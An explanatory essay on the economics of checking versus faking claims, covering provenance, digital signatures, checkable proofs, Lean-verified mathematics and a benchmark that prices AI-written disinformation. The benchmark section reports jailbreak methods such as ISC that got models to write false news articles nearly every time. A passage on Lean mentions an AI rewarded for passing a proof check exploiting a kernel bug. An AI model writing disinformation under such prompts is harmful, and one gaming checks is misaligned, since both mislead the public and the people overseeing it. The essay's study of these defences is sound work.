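# Can checking a claim be made cheaper than faking one? Provenance, source comparison and AI-generated content

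## What would it mean for checking to cost less than faking?

Brandolini's law is the adage that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much effort as producing it. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, posted it on Twitter in January 2013 after watching Silvio Berlusconi on a political talk show. The economist Frédéric Bastiat made the same complaint in 1845, writing that opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while showing what it left out took a long, dry essay.

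Brandolini did not measure the factor of ten; it is a figure of speech. *Brandolini's Law*, in the newsletter Effectiviology, describes the law as a general observation that is sometimes wrong, which seems fair. Anyone can refute "seven eights are 54" as fast as someone else can write it. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, Radio-Canada journalist Jeff Yates spent three days checking a YouTube video that a pineapple importer had made in 15 minutes, a ratio of roughly 100 to one in working hours.

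Brandolini compared one falsehood with one refutation, but in a "Gish gallop" a debater makes many claims in quick succession. Scott (1994) coined the name in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, an essay for scientists considering debates with creationists such as Duane Gish. She describes a creationist who talks for 45 minutes or an hour and makes each error in one short sentence ("there are no transitional forms"), while the scientist has to begin each reply with a lesson in biology or geology. If the scientist answers five errors, the audience still wonders about the sixth. NCSE, the American science-education group that Scott directed, quotes her later definition of the tactic as a flood of information, accurate or not, that an opponent "has no possibility of refuting in the time available".

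Scott suggests two remedies, and both change the rules about who has to do the work rather than offer a better refutation. One is to limit the debate to a few topics and short turns. The creationist gets ten minutes on one topic, the scientist gets five for a rebuttal and the creationist gets two for a reply, and then they swap roles for the next topic. Gish's employer, the Institute for Creation Research, refused to debate whenever it got that offer. The other remedy is to stop defending evolution and make the creationist show that creation science meets the standards of a science.

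Generative AI has made the problem of volume much worse. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how forgeries that used to need a video editor or voice actor now need a prompt, and how one person can try out thousands of variants. So it matters whether rules like Scott's exist for information in general, and whether they could make checking a claim much cheaper than faking one.

### Three different questions

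"Checking" can mean finding out who issued an item, whether anyone has altered it since, or whether what it says is true.

A picture's origin and editing history often don't settle whether the claim made with it is true. Suppose a news agency photographed a flooded street in 2019, and somebody reposts the picture as a scene from this week's storm. The agency did take the picture and nobody has altered it, but the post is false. A phone picture that several messaging apps have recompressed and stripped of any record of its origin may still show exactly what happened. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey of technical tools by the US standards agency, also uses a legitimate item taken out of context as its example of false trust. C2PA, the coalition behind the main industry standard for recording the history of media files, says in its own explainer that "provenance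 information alone cannot tell you" whether content is true.

Software can often determine by itself where an item came from and whether it was altered. Judging whether a claim is true usually takes someone who knows something about the world, so it is tempting to check origin and alteration instead. *The Verification Crisis* (2026), a survey of experts on AI-made disinformation, explicitly recommends replacing "Determining Truth" with "Verifying Provenance" as the goal. The experts wanted tools that show where an item came from, not AI that acts as an arbiter of truth. That is a sensible target for engineers, but a reader who learns that a ministry issued a statement still has to decide whether to believe it.

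### Two costs and two conditions

Let C, the checking cost, be all the money, machine time and human attention spent deciding whether to accept one item. Let F, the fabrication cost, be the cost of producing a falsehood that passes the check in use.

F for the same false article can vary greatly depending on how readers check it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that the cheapest models can write a false news article for about a tenth of a US cent, and that fact-checking it costs more than 20 cents. But a tenth of a cent is F only if the article gets past its readers' check. If they glance at it, it probably does. If they phone the person it quotes, the forger also needs a phone number and a person or cloned voice to answer it. If they accept only articles with a valid digital signature from a particular newspaper, the forger needs that newspaper's secret key, however well the article is written.

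Economists who study manipulation build this into their models. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) separates information that a person can misstate at no cost, such as preferences or needs, from evidence that costs something to falsify, such as a transcript or a disability certificate. The cost of falsifying depends on the evidence the person shows, the evidence they really have, and personal traits like a talent for gaming the system or a dislike of lying. F therefore also differs between forgers, and a system open to everyone has to withstand the forger with the lowest F. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) adds the order of moves to the model. An employer picks a test, and the bad candidate sees it before deciding how much effort to put into faking a pass. A check that works only because nobody has yet tried to beat it may have a very low F.

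When does faking pay? Write G for what the forger gains if the fake passes and p for the chance that it does. If passing is uncertain, count F as the cost of one attempt built for that check. Then faking pays when

p × G > F,

or, put differently, when the gain is larger than F/p, the average cost of one success. At a tenth of a cent per attempt and one success in ten thousand, a success costs $10, so any swindle worth more than $10 is worth trying. A check that is ten times harder to fool raises that to $100, which plenty of swindles still clear.

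A check is easier to beat when a forger can retry. If it stops 99 fakes out of 100 and a forger sends 300, each with an independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A high rejection rate therefore protects much less than it seems to when attempts are nearly free. It protects more when each attempt costs real money, because the forger also has to pay for the attempts that fail.

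The defender's total cost is simpler to calculate. It is the number of items, N, times C. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) applies this to scientific papers. Peer review can cope only while the total cost of verifying papers stays within what the community can supply. The effort of writing a plausible paper used to limit N and so acted as a rough filter, which AI has weakened.

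The total work also depends on how many people repeat the same checks. Ma points out that every reader who wants to verify a paper has to reconstruct its argument afresh. If a thousand readers each check every item, the total is a thousand times N × C, but it falls to N × C if they can all rely on one check of each item. To do that, they have to trust whoever did the checking and see the result. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) makes the second point about social media, where a correction doesn't help someone who believed the falsehood and never sees the reply. Ferrara expects personalised messages to make this worse, since groups that never see the same claims cannot share a rebuttal.

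Ma doubts that better AI checkers could bring C down far enough for N to stop mattering, and gives two reasons. First, paper mills and other low-effort actors can keep using unreliable systems however good the best ones become. Second, a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to work through them one at a time. The first reason is solid. The second is less convincing as it stands, because a cheaper checker lowers the cost of every check just as a cheaper generator lowers the cost of every fake. A harder problem to solve is that a forger can often run the same checker before submitting, and send only what passes.

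### Refuting a claim, or waiting for proof

Everything so far assumes that somebody has to deal with each falsehood as it arrives. A bank instead puts the burden of proof on the person making the claim. When a stranger says that an account is theirs, the bank asks for the card and the PIN, and does nothing until it gets them.

Who does the work depends on whether claims are accepted by default. If a claim stands until someone refutes it, the listener has to do all the checking, N × C. If a claim isn't accepted until its maker proves it, the maker has to produce the proof first, and the listener only has to check that proof. The listener can decline to accept a claim without calling it false, as a bank does when a stranger brings no proof.

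Suppose a local newsroom gets 1,000 tips a day, of which 10 are true. Each of the 990 false tips costs its maker a cent to produce and earns its maker $50 if printed. Investigating a tip costs the newsroom $20 in reporter time. Now suppose the newsroom reads only tips that come with a certain kind of proof. An honest sender pays $5 to obtain the proof, the newsroom pays 10 cents to check it, and a forger would have to pay $400 to counterfeit it.

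| Who pays, per day | Newsroom investigates every tip | Newsroom reads only tips with proof |
|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | $20,000 | $100 at most |
| Honest senders | nothing | $50 |
| Forgers | $9.90 | $400 for each fake that passes, to gain $50 |

The newsroom's bill falls by a factor of 200, and the forgers have no reason to continue. But honest senders, who used to pay nothing, now pay $5 each, and a true tip goes unread if its sender cannot get the proof. The table does not include that harm. The figures also assume that the proof helps show whether the tip is true. Proof of who sent it would help much less.

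The result depends most on the $400 cost of counterfeiting the proof. If a new tool cuts that to $4, all 990 fakes become worth making, since together they cost $3,960 and bring in $49,500. The newsroom, relying on its ten-cent check, prints every one, and would have been better off with the expensive reporters.

The same worry applies to Ma's own remedy for science, the "blueprint". Authors would set out their claims, evidence and assumptions once, in a linked diagram, so that every later reader could inspect the parts easily. This moves work from readers to authors and should lower C. But it may not raise F, since a language model can presumably fill in a diagram as easily as it writes a paper.

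### Gaps that close and gaps that last

A check can work for years only because faking happens to be hard at the time. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) documents a case from Freelancer.com, where applicants for coding jobs send a short written proposal along with a price. Before large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job.

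Language models then let workers tailor proposals with almost no effort. Employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring, and a well-tailored proposal no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers in this market hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

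A signal can remain informative at first even when faking it is cheap. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output and pass it off as their own. Employers can still identify the more able workers, because those workers respond by submitting more. But once AI is abundant and workers can also sell output on the side, what a worker submits no longer depends on their effort.

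Faces and voices have also become easier to fake. Ferrara recounts a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024, in which an employee joined a video meeting with people who appeared to be senior colleagues and then authorised large transfers. The fraudsters had assembled the meeting from publicly available video and voice recordings. Recognising a colleague on a live call was a good check while most criminals could not fake that colleague's face and voice.

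Checking has a structural advantage if it still costs less than faking when forgers get better tools, because faking needs something those tools do not supply. There are four main candidates for such an advantage.

A secret key is the clearest example of something that makes faking harder than checking. A forger without the key has no known practical way to make a valid signature, even with a more fluent model.

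Physical events are also hard to fake with a language model, which can write exam answers but cannot sit an exam in person. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a field experiment at a UK university in which examiners missed 94% of AI-written exam answers. They note that the accountancy body ACCA moved its exams into test centres from March 2026, wherever centres exist.

Independent witnesses are harder to assess, because AI can generate any number of witnesses. Ferrara warns of invented people whose accounts stay consistent over time and across platforms. A witness adds much only if the forger doesn't control them, and establishing that takes effort.

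Putting money at risk works more directly. If a speaker puts up $1,000 and loses it when a judge finds the claim false, the expected cost of lying is $1,000 times the chance of getting caught, however easy the claim was to produce. But the judge has to check the claim, so C still matters.

None of the four is completely secure. A model that cannot compute a key may still persuade a clerk to hand one over, and Ferrara expects AI to automate this kind of deception. But the forger must then attack a person or a device as well as produce convincing content, which is usually slower and riskier than producing the content alone.

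### Some technical terms

*Provenance* is the record of where an item came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. C2PA's standard attaches such records to media files in signed blocks called manifests, known to the public as Content Credentials. A picture can mislead even if its provenance record is complete and genuine.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any of the hashed data changes. According to NIST's glossary entry for *hash function*, with a good one nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same output. A forger therefore cannot feasibly doctor a photograph and keep its old fingerprint.

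A *digital signature* is a code that the signer computes from a file, usually from its hash, with a secret private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. NIST's *digital signature* entry says that a signature provides evidence of origin, evidence that the data is intact, and "non-repudiation", meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. The entry does not list evidence that the content is true. A signature also does not reveal what happened to a file before signing; NIST's *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications* (2006) refers only to detecting changes made afterward.

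A public key is a long number, so a reader also needs to know whose it is. According to NIST's *certificate* entry, a *certificate* is a statement that ties the key to its owner, signed by a trusted party called the certification authority. If a thief gets the private key, the authority can withdraw the certificate, which is called *revocation*.

A *watermark* is a signal hidden in the pixels, sound or word choice of the content itself, where a matching detector can find it. It can survive when a website strips out the records attached to a file, and C2PA uses watermarks to reconnect a picture with its lost manifest. But a forger can avoid watermarks by using a generator that doesn't add them.

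## Where is checking already far cheaper than faking?

A laptop can check a digital signature in a fraction of a millisecond. Forging one at the common "128-bit" security level takes about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) steps by the best publicly known methods. A billion computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would need about ten trillion years. Mathematical proofs that a computer can check have a similar gap between the effort of checking and faking, and at least one researcher has tried to give news the same property.

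### How signatures get their advantage

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, works the same way, and an example with small numbers can be followed by hand. The signer picks two primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. Knowing the primes lets the signer work out a private exponent, which here is 7. To sign a file whose hash is 2, the signer raises 2 to the seventh power, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. Anyone can check it using only the published numbers, by raising 29 to the third power, which gives 24,389, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the file's hash.

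A forger needs the private exponent to sign a different file, and the best known way to get it is to factor 33. That is trivial, but nobody has published a practical way to factor the 900-digit products that give RSA roughly 128-bit security. Elliptic-curve signatures, which are newer and use much shorter keys, rely on a different problem of the same kind, in which it is easy to compute the public key from the private key but hard to do the reverse.

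Signers can also widen the gap by using longer keys. Doubling an elliptic-curve key from 256 to 512 bits squares the forger's work, from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2²⁵⁶, while the checker's work grows perhaps four to eight times. Even a computer a million times faster than today's would only reduce 2¹²⁸ steps to the equivalent of 2¹⁰⁸, so forgers try to steal keys instead.

All of this assumes that attackers have nothing better than the best publicly known methods. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that, for many schemes, cryptographers have proved that anyone with a fast way to break the scheme would also have a fast way to solve a particular mathematical problem. They haven't proved that the problem is hard, but they believe it is, mostly because many clever people have tried and failed to solve it.

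### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

In 2026 researchers also began using AI to look for weaknesses in signature schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published that July, describes how the company's researchers used its AI model, Claude, to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK. HAWK is a "post-quantum" signature scheme, meaning it is designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. It was still a candidate, and no production system depended on it.

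On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It referred to discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means changing algorithms rather than patching the software. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods, and they plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum schemes in the first half of 2027.

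They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders have had to guess. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. According to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, Prince then withdrew this advice and told them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256 and Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". RSA and the larger curve P-384 might still serve as a stopgap. Part of the evidence is that the NSA's guidance still allows both for some purposes. Hurst is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys, so they would probably appear in the new advisory with or without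 an attack. That seems a good reason not to treat the inference as settled.

This matters for signed photographs because C2PA's standard has allowed signers to use both P-256 and Ed25519. If Valsorda is right, someone who knew the method might be able to work out a newspaper's private key from its public one. They could then sign any picture in the newspaper's name, and readers' software would accept it. A forger would need to do a computation instead of stealing the key, and nobody outside a small group knows how big that computation is.

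Old signatures would also become less reliable. A forger with a recovered key could sign a new picture and date it 2024, so a genuine signature from 2024 would no longer prove much by itself. An archive can guard against this by having a trusted timestamping service sign the hashes of its files now, using a post-quantum scheme. The archive can later show that those files existed before forgers could recover keys.

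The findings don't imply that signed media in general has stopped working. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the US post-quantum standards, which include a signature scheme called ML-DSA, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. But HAWK was also meant to be a post-quantum scheme, so a newer design isn't necessarily secure. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reports that the episode has shifted attention from trusting any single algorithm to being able to replace one quickly. Replacing an algorithm is easier on a website than on a camera that its owner may never update.

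The case for secret keys therefore needs a qualification, because a model that is better at mathematics might be able to forge signatures, even though one that is only more fluent can't. Checking a signature will stay much easier than forging one only if some suitable mathematical problem really is hard, and if signers switch to it before forgers can break signatures based on the old one.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

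Signatures are one of many cases where checking a proposed answer takes much less work than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. Sudoku puzzles and school timetables have the same property.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. If P and NP were the same, a fast method for forging digital signatures would exist, since anyone can check a valid signature quickly. A proof that forging is always hard would therefore prove that P and NP differ.

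The definition of NP covers only the "yes" answers. A school can prove that a workable timetable exists by showing one, but proving that none exists may take an enormous argument, because it has to rule out every possibility. Similarly, outside mathematics, one good record can establish that a meeting took place, but showing that it never happened is much harder.

The HAWK attack was hard to find but is easy to check. Green (2026) points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone who doubts it can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice. Anthropic's other July result, a faster attack on a cut-down version of the AES cipher, is harder to confirm because it is a subtle saving in a computation too large to run, so someone has to check the argument.

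### Checking a proof by reading a few random places

Even a mechanical check can take a long time if the proof is long. *Probabilistically checkable proofs* (PCPs) let a checker read only a few randomly chosen places, however long the proof is.

If one line in a million of an ordinary proof is wrong, a checker who reads ten random lines will almost certainly miss it. So the prover first has to rewrite the proof in a form where any mistake affects a large share of the text.

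One simple encoding uses odd and even sums. Suppose the proof is a string of bits, such as 1011. For every selection of positions, the prover records whether the bits at those positions add to an odd or even number. Four bits give a table of 16 entries. The tables for any two different strings of the same length differ in exactly half their entries. For instance, if only the third bit differs, the tables differ on the eight selections that include the third position.

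The checker then makes two kinds of test:

- *Is this a genuine table of sums?* A cheat could fill it with anything. The checker picks two selections at random and looks up both, plus a third made of the positions that appear in exactly one of the two. In a genuine table the first two entries always add up to the third (odd plus odd is even, odd plus even is odd). A table that is far from genuine will often fail.
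- *Does the string obey the rules for a valid proof?* One rule might be that bits 1, 2 and 4 have an even sum. The checker flips a coin for each rule to decide whether to include it, then adds the included rules together. The total is another statement about whether certain bits have an odd or even sum, so the checker can test it by looking up one entry. If the string breaks even a single rule, the combined rule fails half the time.

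Rules that multiply bits together need a second, larger table of the same sort, but each round of testing still takes only a few look-ups. If a round misses a bad proof half the time, twenty rounds will all miss it about once in a million attempts.

This encoding is impractically large. A proof of 1,000 bits would need a table of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The PCP theorem, in the form that Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy published in 1998, guarantees an encoding whose length grows only as a fixed power of the original proof's length. The checker still needs only a constant number of look-ups.

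The prover must also fix the table before seeing the checker's questions, or they could invent answers to fit them. A *Merkle tree* is the usual way to do this. The prover hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which they publish. For a table of a billion entries, the prover can later show that any one entry belongs to it by providing about 30 hashes.

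This works only after somebody has turned the claim into a formal statement, because the checker needs exact rules to combine. A programmer can do that for "this program, run on this data, prints 7", but nobody knows how to do it for "the minister misled parliament", which depends on what the minister knew and what counts as misleading. Even when the claim is formal, the proof covers only the step from the data to the result, so a statistics office could invent its unemployment figures and still prove that it had averaged them correctly.

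### Machine-checked mathematics

Claims are easiest to formalize in mathematics. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that people usually leave the checking to a computer. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small program called a *kernel* accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

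The biggest test of this so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no conventional paper that a mathematician could read. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

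Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists run times for several independent checkers. The fastest accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80. A referee reading one line per second, without sleeping, would need more than six months to get through the proof's 17 million lines. The checkers ran on a 62-gigabyte file exported from the Lean code after it had compiled. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can download the file and repeat the fastest check, and the processor time should cost less than a dollar at typical cloud prices.

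Faking a proof is even harder than forging a signature. A forged signature is a number that exists but that the forger can't find, whereas a valid proof of a false theorem doesn't exist, assuming the axioms of mathematics are consistent, so even a more capable AI can't find one. The forger can only attack the checking software or the statement that the proof is supposed to establish.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such claims, mentions a recent bug in Lean's kernel that affected its guarantee to reject false proofs. It also discusses the risk that an AI rewarded for passing the check might exploit a bug like that. For the Riemann proof, volunteers ran several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, so a forger would have had to fool all of them with the same file. Two of the checkers have been formally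 proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so that any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

### What people still have to check

No kernel can check whether the formal statement means what readers think it means. The Xena post gives the example of a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

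Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon discover this mistake. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone defined "simple group" so that no group qualified, every statement of the form "all simple groups have property P" would be true, and a kernel would correctly accept a short proof of it.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done this work in advance. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, before any proof existed. The one-line statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. Number theorists had already vetted it, and neither Alpöge nor Claude had written it. The Lean and Mathlib communities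 then used two independent tools to confirm that the 17 million lines prove exactly this statement.

This made the proof easy to replace. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. The theorem statements were identical to the originals, so nobody had to vet them again.

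Other results need much more human checking. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

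Sometimes the statement is very long. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, fills thousands of pages, and the company Axiom Math has produced a Lean proof of it. To know what the Lean proof establishes, a reader has to trust about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code managed to prove it. This is reasonable evidence against a random mistake in the definitions, which would probably have made the theorem false, but much weaker evidence against a mistake chosen on purpose.

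Checking a proof is also different from understanding it. Mathematicians could be sure from the Riemann proof that the theorem was true well before they could explain why. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft, written with help from three companies' AI models, that explains the proof in more traditional terms, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

### An attempt to do the same for news

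In *Verification Cost Asymmetry in Cognitive Warfare*, Luberisse (2025) tries to apply these ideas to public information. The goal is to let an ordinary reader check a government report or a health claim with a few taps, using signatures and a method inspired by probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs).

The central quantity is a ratio:

VCA = (average checking cost for audience A) ÷ (average checking cost for audience H)

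Audience H is the "home" population, which has the checking software, and audience A is an "adversary" population without it. The effort for each audience is the number of steps a person takes plus a weighted amount of machine time.

A reader's software would check a *fact bundle*. To make one, the publisher hashes all the sources behind a claim, maps how the claim derives from them, encodes that map with some redundancy, summarises it in the top hash of a Merkle tree and signs the whole package. The reader's software checks the signature, then tests a few random places in the map for consistency. In Luberisse's analysis, the chance that a bad bundle passes k of these spot checks is at most 1 in 2ᵏ.

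Luberisse reports an experiment in which 240 people judged health claims under time pressure. Those with bundles averaged 4.2 seconds and 1.8 checking actions, compared with 15.7 seconds and 12.3 actions for those without. The paper reports equivalent accuracy in the two groups but gives no figures for it. The group without bundles may have done little real checking, since 12.3 actions in 15.7 seconds leaves about 1.3 seconds for each.

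The paper's more striking figure, a ratio of 25 to 1, comes from an invented scenario rather than the experiment. In the scenario, forgers circulate six altered versions of a government report, the "Acme Economic Report 2026". A reader with the software taps three times, while one without it compares versions, follows up citations and perhaps phones the press office, which Luberisse puts at 50 to 100 steps or more. Taking 75 as typical and dividing by three gives 25. Luberisse calls this ratio "measured", but nobody carried out either set of steps. Luberisse also reports preliminary field results of between 15 and 47 to 1, but the effort for the audience without bundles was partly simulated. In the laboratory, the ratio was under 4 for time and about 7 for actions.

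A bigger problem is that the ratio compares the effort of checking for two groups of readers and leaves out the effort of forging. It would double if checking took twice as long for people without the software, even if nobody else benefited and forgery became no harder. Luberisse treats the extra effort for the adversary population as part of the design. But in the Acme scenario, the people who face that extra effort are readers who lack the app, while forgers don't need to check anything.

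An outsider who alters the Acme report doesn't have the department's key, so the software would reject all six forgeries by checking the signature, before the reader tapped anything. The spot checks could matter only if the department itself signed an inconsistent bundle. By Luberisse's formula, three spot checks would miss a bad bundle up to one time in eight. A program could run a hundred of them automatically in well under a second, so there seems to be little reason to have a person do them.

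Luberisse's proof relies on the PCP theorem, which applies only to formal statements, but the paper doesn't explain how to turn "this source supports this conclusion" into exact rules that a program could test. Without those rules, a spot check can confirm that a cited document is the one the publisher put in the bundle, but not that the document supports the claim.

Luberisse acknowledges part of this, claiming to verify only provenance, not truth, and listing trusted signers among the assumptions. That is a large assumption, because a dishonest publisher can sign a consistent bundle. Suppose the department in the scenario wanted unemployment to look 1.2 points lower than it was. Its staff could change the headline figure, adjust every appendix to match, then build and sign the bundle. Every hash would be correct, every spot check would pass, and readers would see a green checkmark about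 15 seconds later.

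## How much do fabricating and checking cost today?

Most claims in the news come without a proof that a computer could check, so someone has to look for evidence. The prices quoted earlier for writing and checking a false article come from *VEX-Bench*, a September 2026 study that priced both jobs on the same articles.

### The price of a false article

The researchers took 60 topics from news coverage between January 2025 and March 2026, ten each in health, politics, public safety, finance, identity groups and the environment. They asked seven AI models for a misleading article of 200 to 400 words on each topic, once from scratch and once by distorting a real article. They asked for each article in seven different ways, for a total of 5,880 requests (7 models × 7 ways of asking × 60 topics × 2 types of article).

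Models often refused a plain request. Three of the other methods (ISC, JNB and PAP) are "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Of these, only ISC almost always worked. The remaining three methods simply tell the model to write or rewrite an article, and models complied with one of them, DisinfoCap, about 94% of the time. Costs are averages in US cents per article.

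| Method | What the prompt asks for | Complied: invent / distort | Writing | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A misleading article that will spread | 31.9% / 15.0% | 0.77 | 16.85 |
| DisinfoCap | A news article supporting a given narrative | 93.8% / 94.5% | 0.90 | 14.17 |
| ISC | A jailbreak named after "internal safety collapse" | 99.5% / 98.1% | 2.83 | 23.00 |
| JNB | Fake news, written in a role such as political agitator | 47.9% / 68.8% | 1.03 | 17.99 |
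| MisinfoQA | An informative article, or a real one with a fact changed | 70.2% / 73.8% | 1.14 | 16.86 |
| PoisonedRAG | A reference entry that states a falsehood as fact | 69.5% / 75.5% | 1.24 | 17.17 |
| PAP | A request that another AI has made more persuasive | 47.1% / 47.4% | 1.27 | 17.40 |

Refusals offer little protection, because a forger can choose a model that complies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every direct request to invent an article, but Grok-4.1-Fast, the cheapest of the seven models, never refused the ISC prompt. A model that complies doesn't always write something false, though. GPT-5.4 answered 63% of the direct requests, and the checking agent found support for 92.5% of the claims in what it wrote.

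The choice of model matters far more to the writer's costs than to the checker's:

| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking: total | Checking: web search | Checking: AI model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 14.36 | 7.24 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 13.79 | 6.87 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 10.71 | 6.05 | 15.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 10.61 | 6.00 | 15.0 |
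| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 10.51 | 6.35 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 11.50 | 6.39 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 9.44 | 6.03 | 3.6 |
| All articles | 1.45 | 17.86 | 11.46 | 6.40 | 12.4 |

The writing costs are measured, but they leave out failed attempts. The checking costs are estimates, based on the number of web searches the agent ran, at 2.5 cents each, and the length of the AI model's transcripts. Search makes up about two-thirds of the checking cost, so the ratio of checking cost to writing cost depends heavily on the price of a search. If a search cost a tenth of a cent, the average check would cost about 7 cents and the overall ratio would fall from 12 to about 5. For Grok's articles, the ratio would still be around 60.

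### What the checker gets for its money

The checking agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web access. Its instructions were to split each article into 10 to 20 claims, search for evidence on each, open the pages it found and copy the relevant passage. If the agent called a claim refuted without citing a source that refuted it, a program changed the verdict to "insufficient".

In one example, Grok invented a story about a 2024 interest-rate decision by the US Federal Reserve. All nine people, institutions and contact details that the agent looked up were real, but only one of the five claims held up. In the story, Governor Michelle Bowman dissented in a 9–1 vote, but the Fed's records show a unanimous one. The agent could easily check this against public records. It was less useful for claims that needed an expert or private data, where part of the 18 cents was spent on reaching a verdict of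 "don't know".

The average search cost per article covers four or five searches, which is not many for 10 to 20 claims. *VEX-Bench* doesn't report the agent's accuracy. The closest evidence is that the agent found support for about 96% of the claims in the original articles that the models were asked to distort. The other 4% may have been wrong, or true but hard to confirm. The study also assumes that nobody has planted false evidence for the agent to find.

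### Checking one claim at a time

Other systems look much cheaper. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes one that costs about $1 per 100 claims. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, plans the searches, summarises each page, decides whether to search again and gives a verdict. Checking a claim takes 66 seconds on a data-centre chip.

In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) gave AI agents professional fact-checking methods from the news agency AFP's published guidelines, such as verifying a quotation separately from the events around it. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the guidelines raised accuracy from 70.8% to 74.8% and the cost per claim from 1.1 cents to 7 cents, because the model had to read about nine times as much text. The smaller GPT-4o-Mini reached 74.2% for 0.43 cents per claim.

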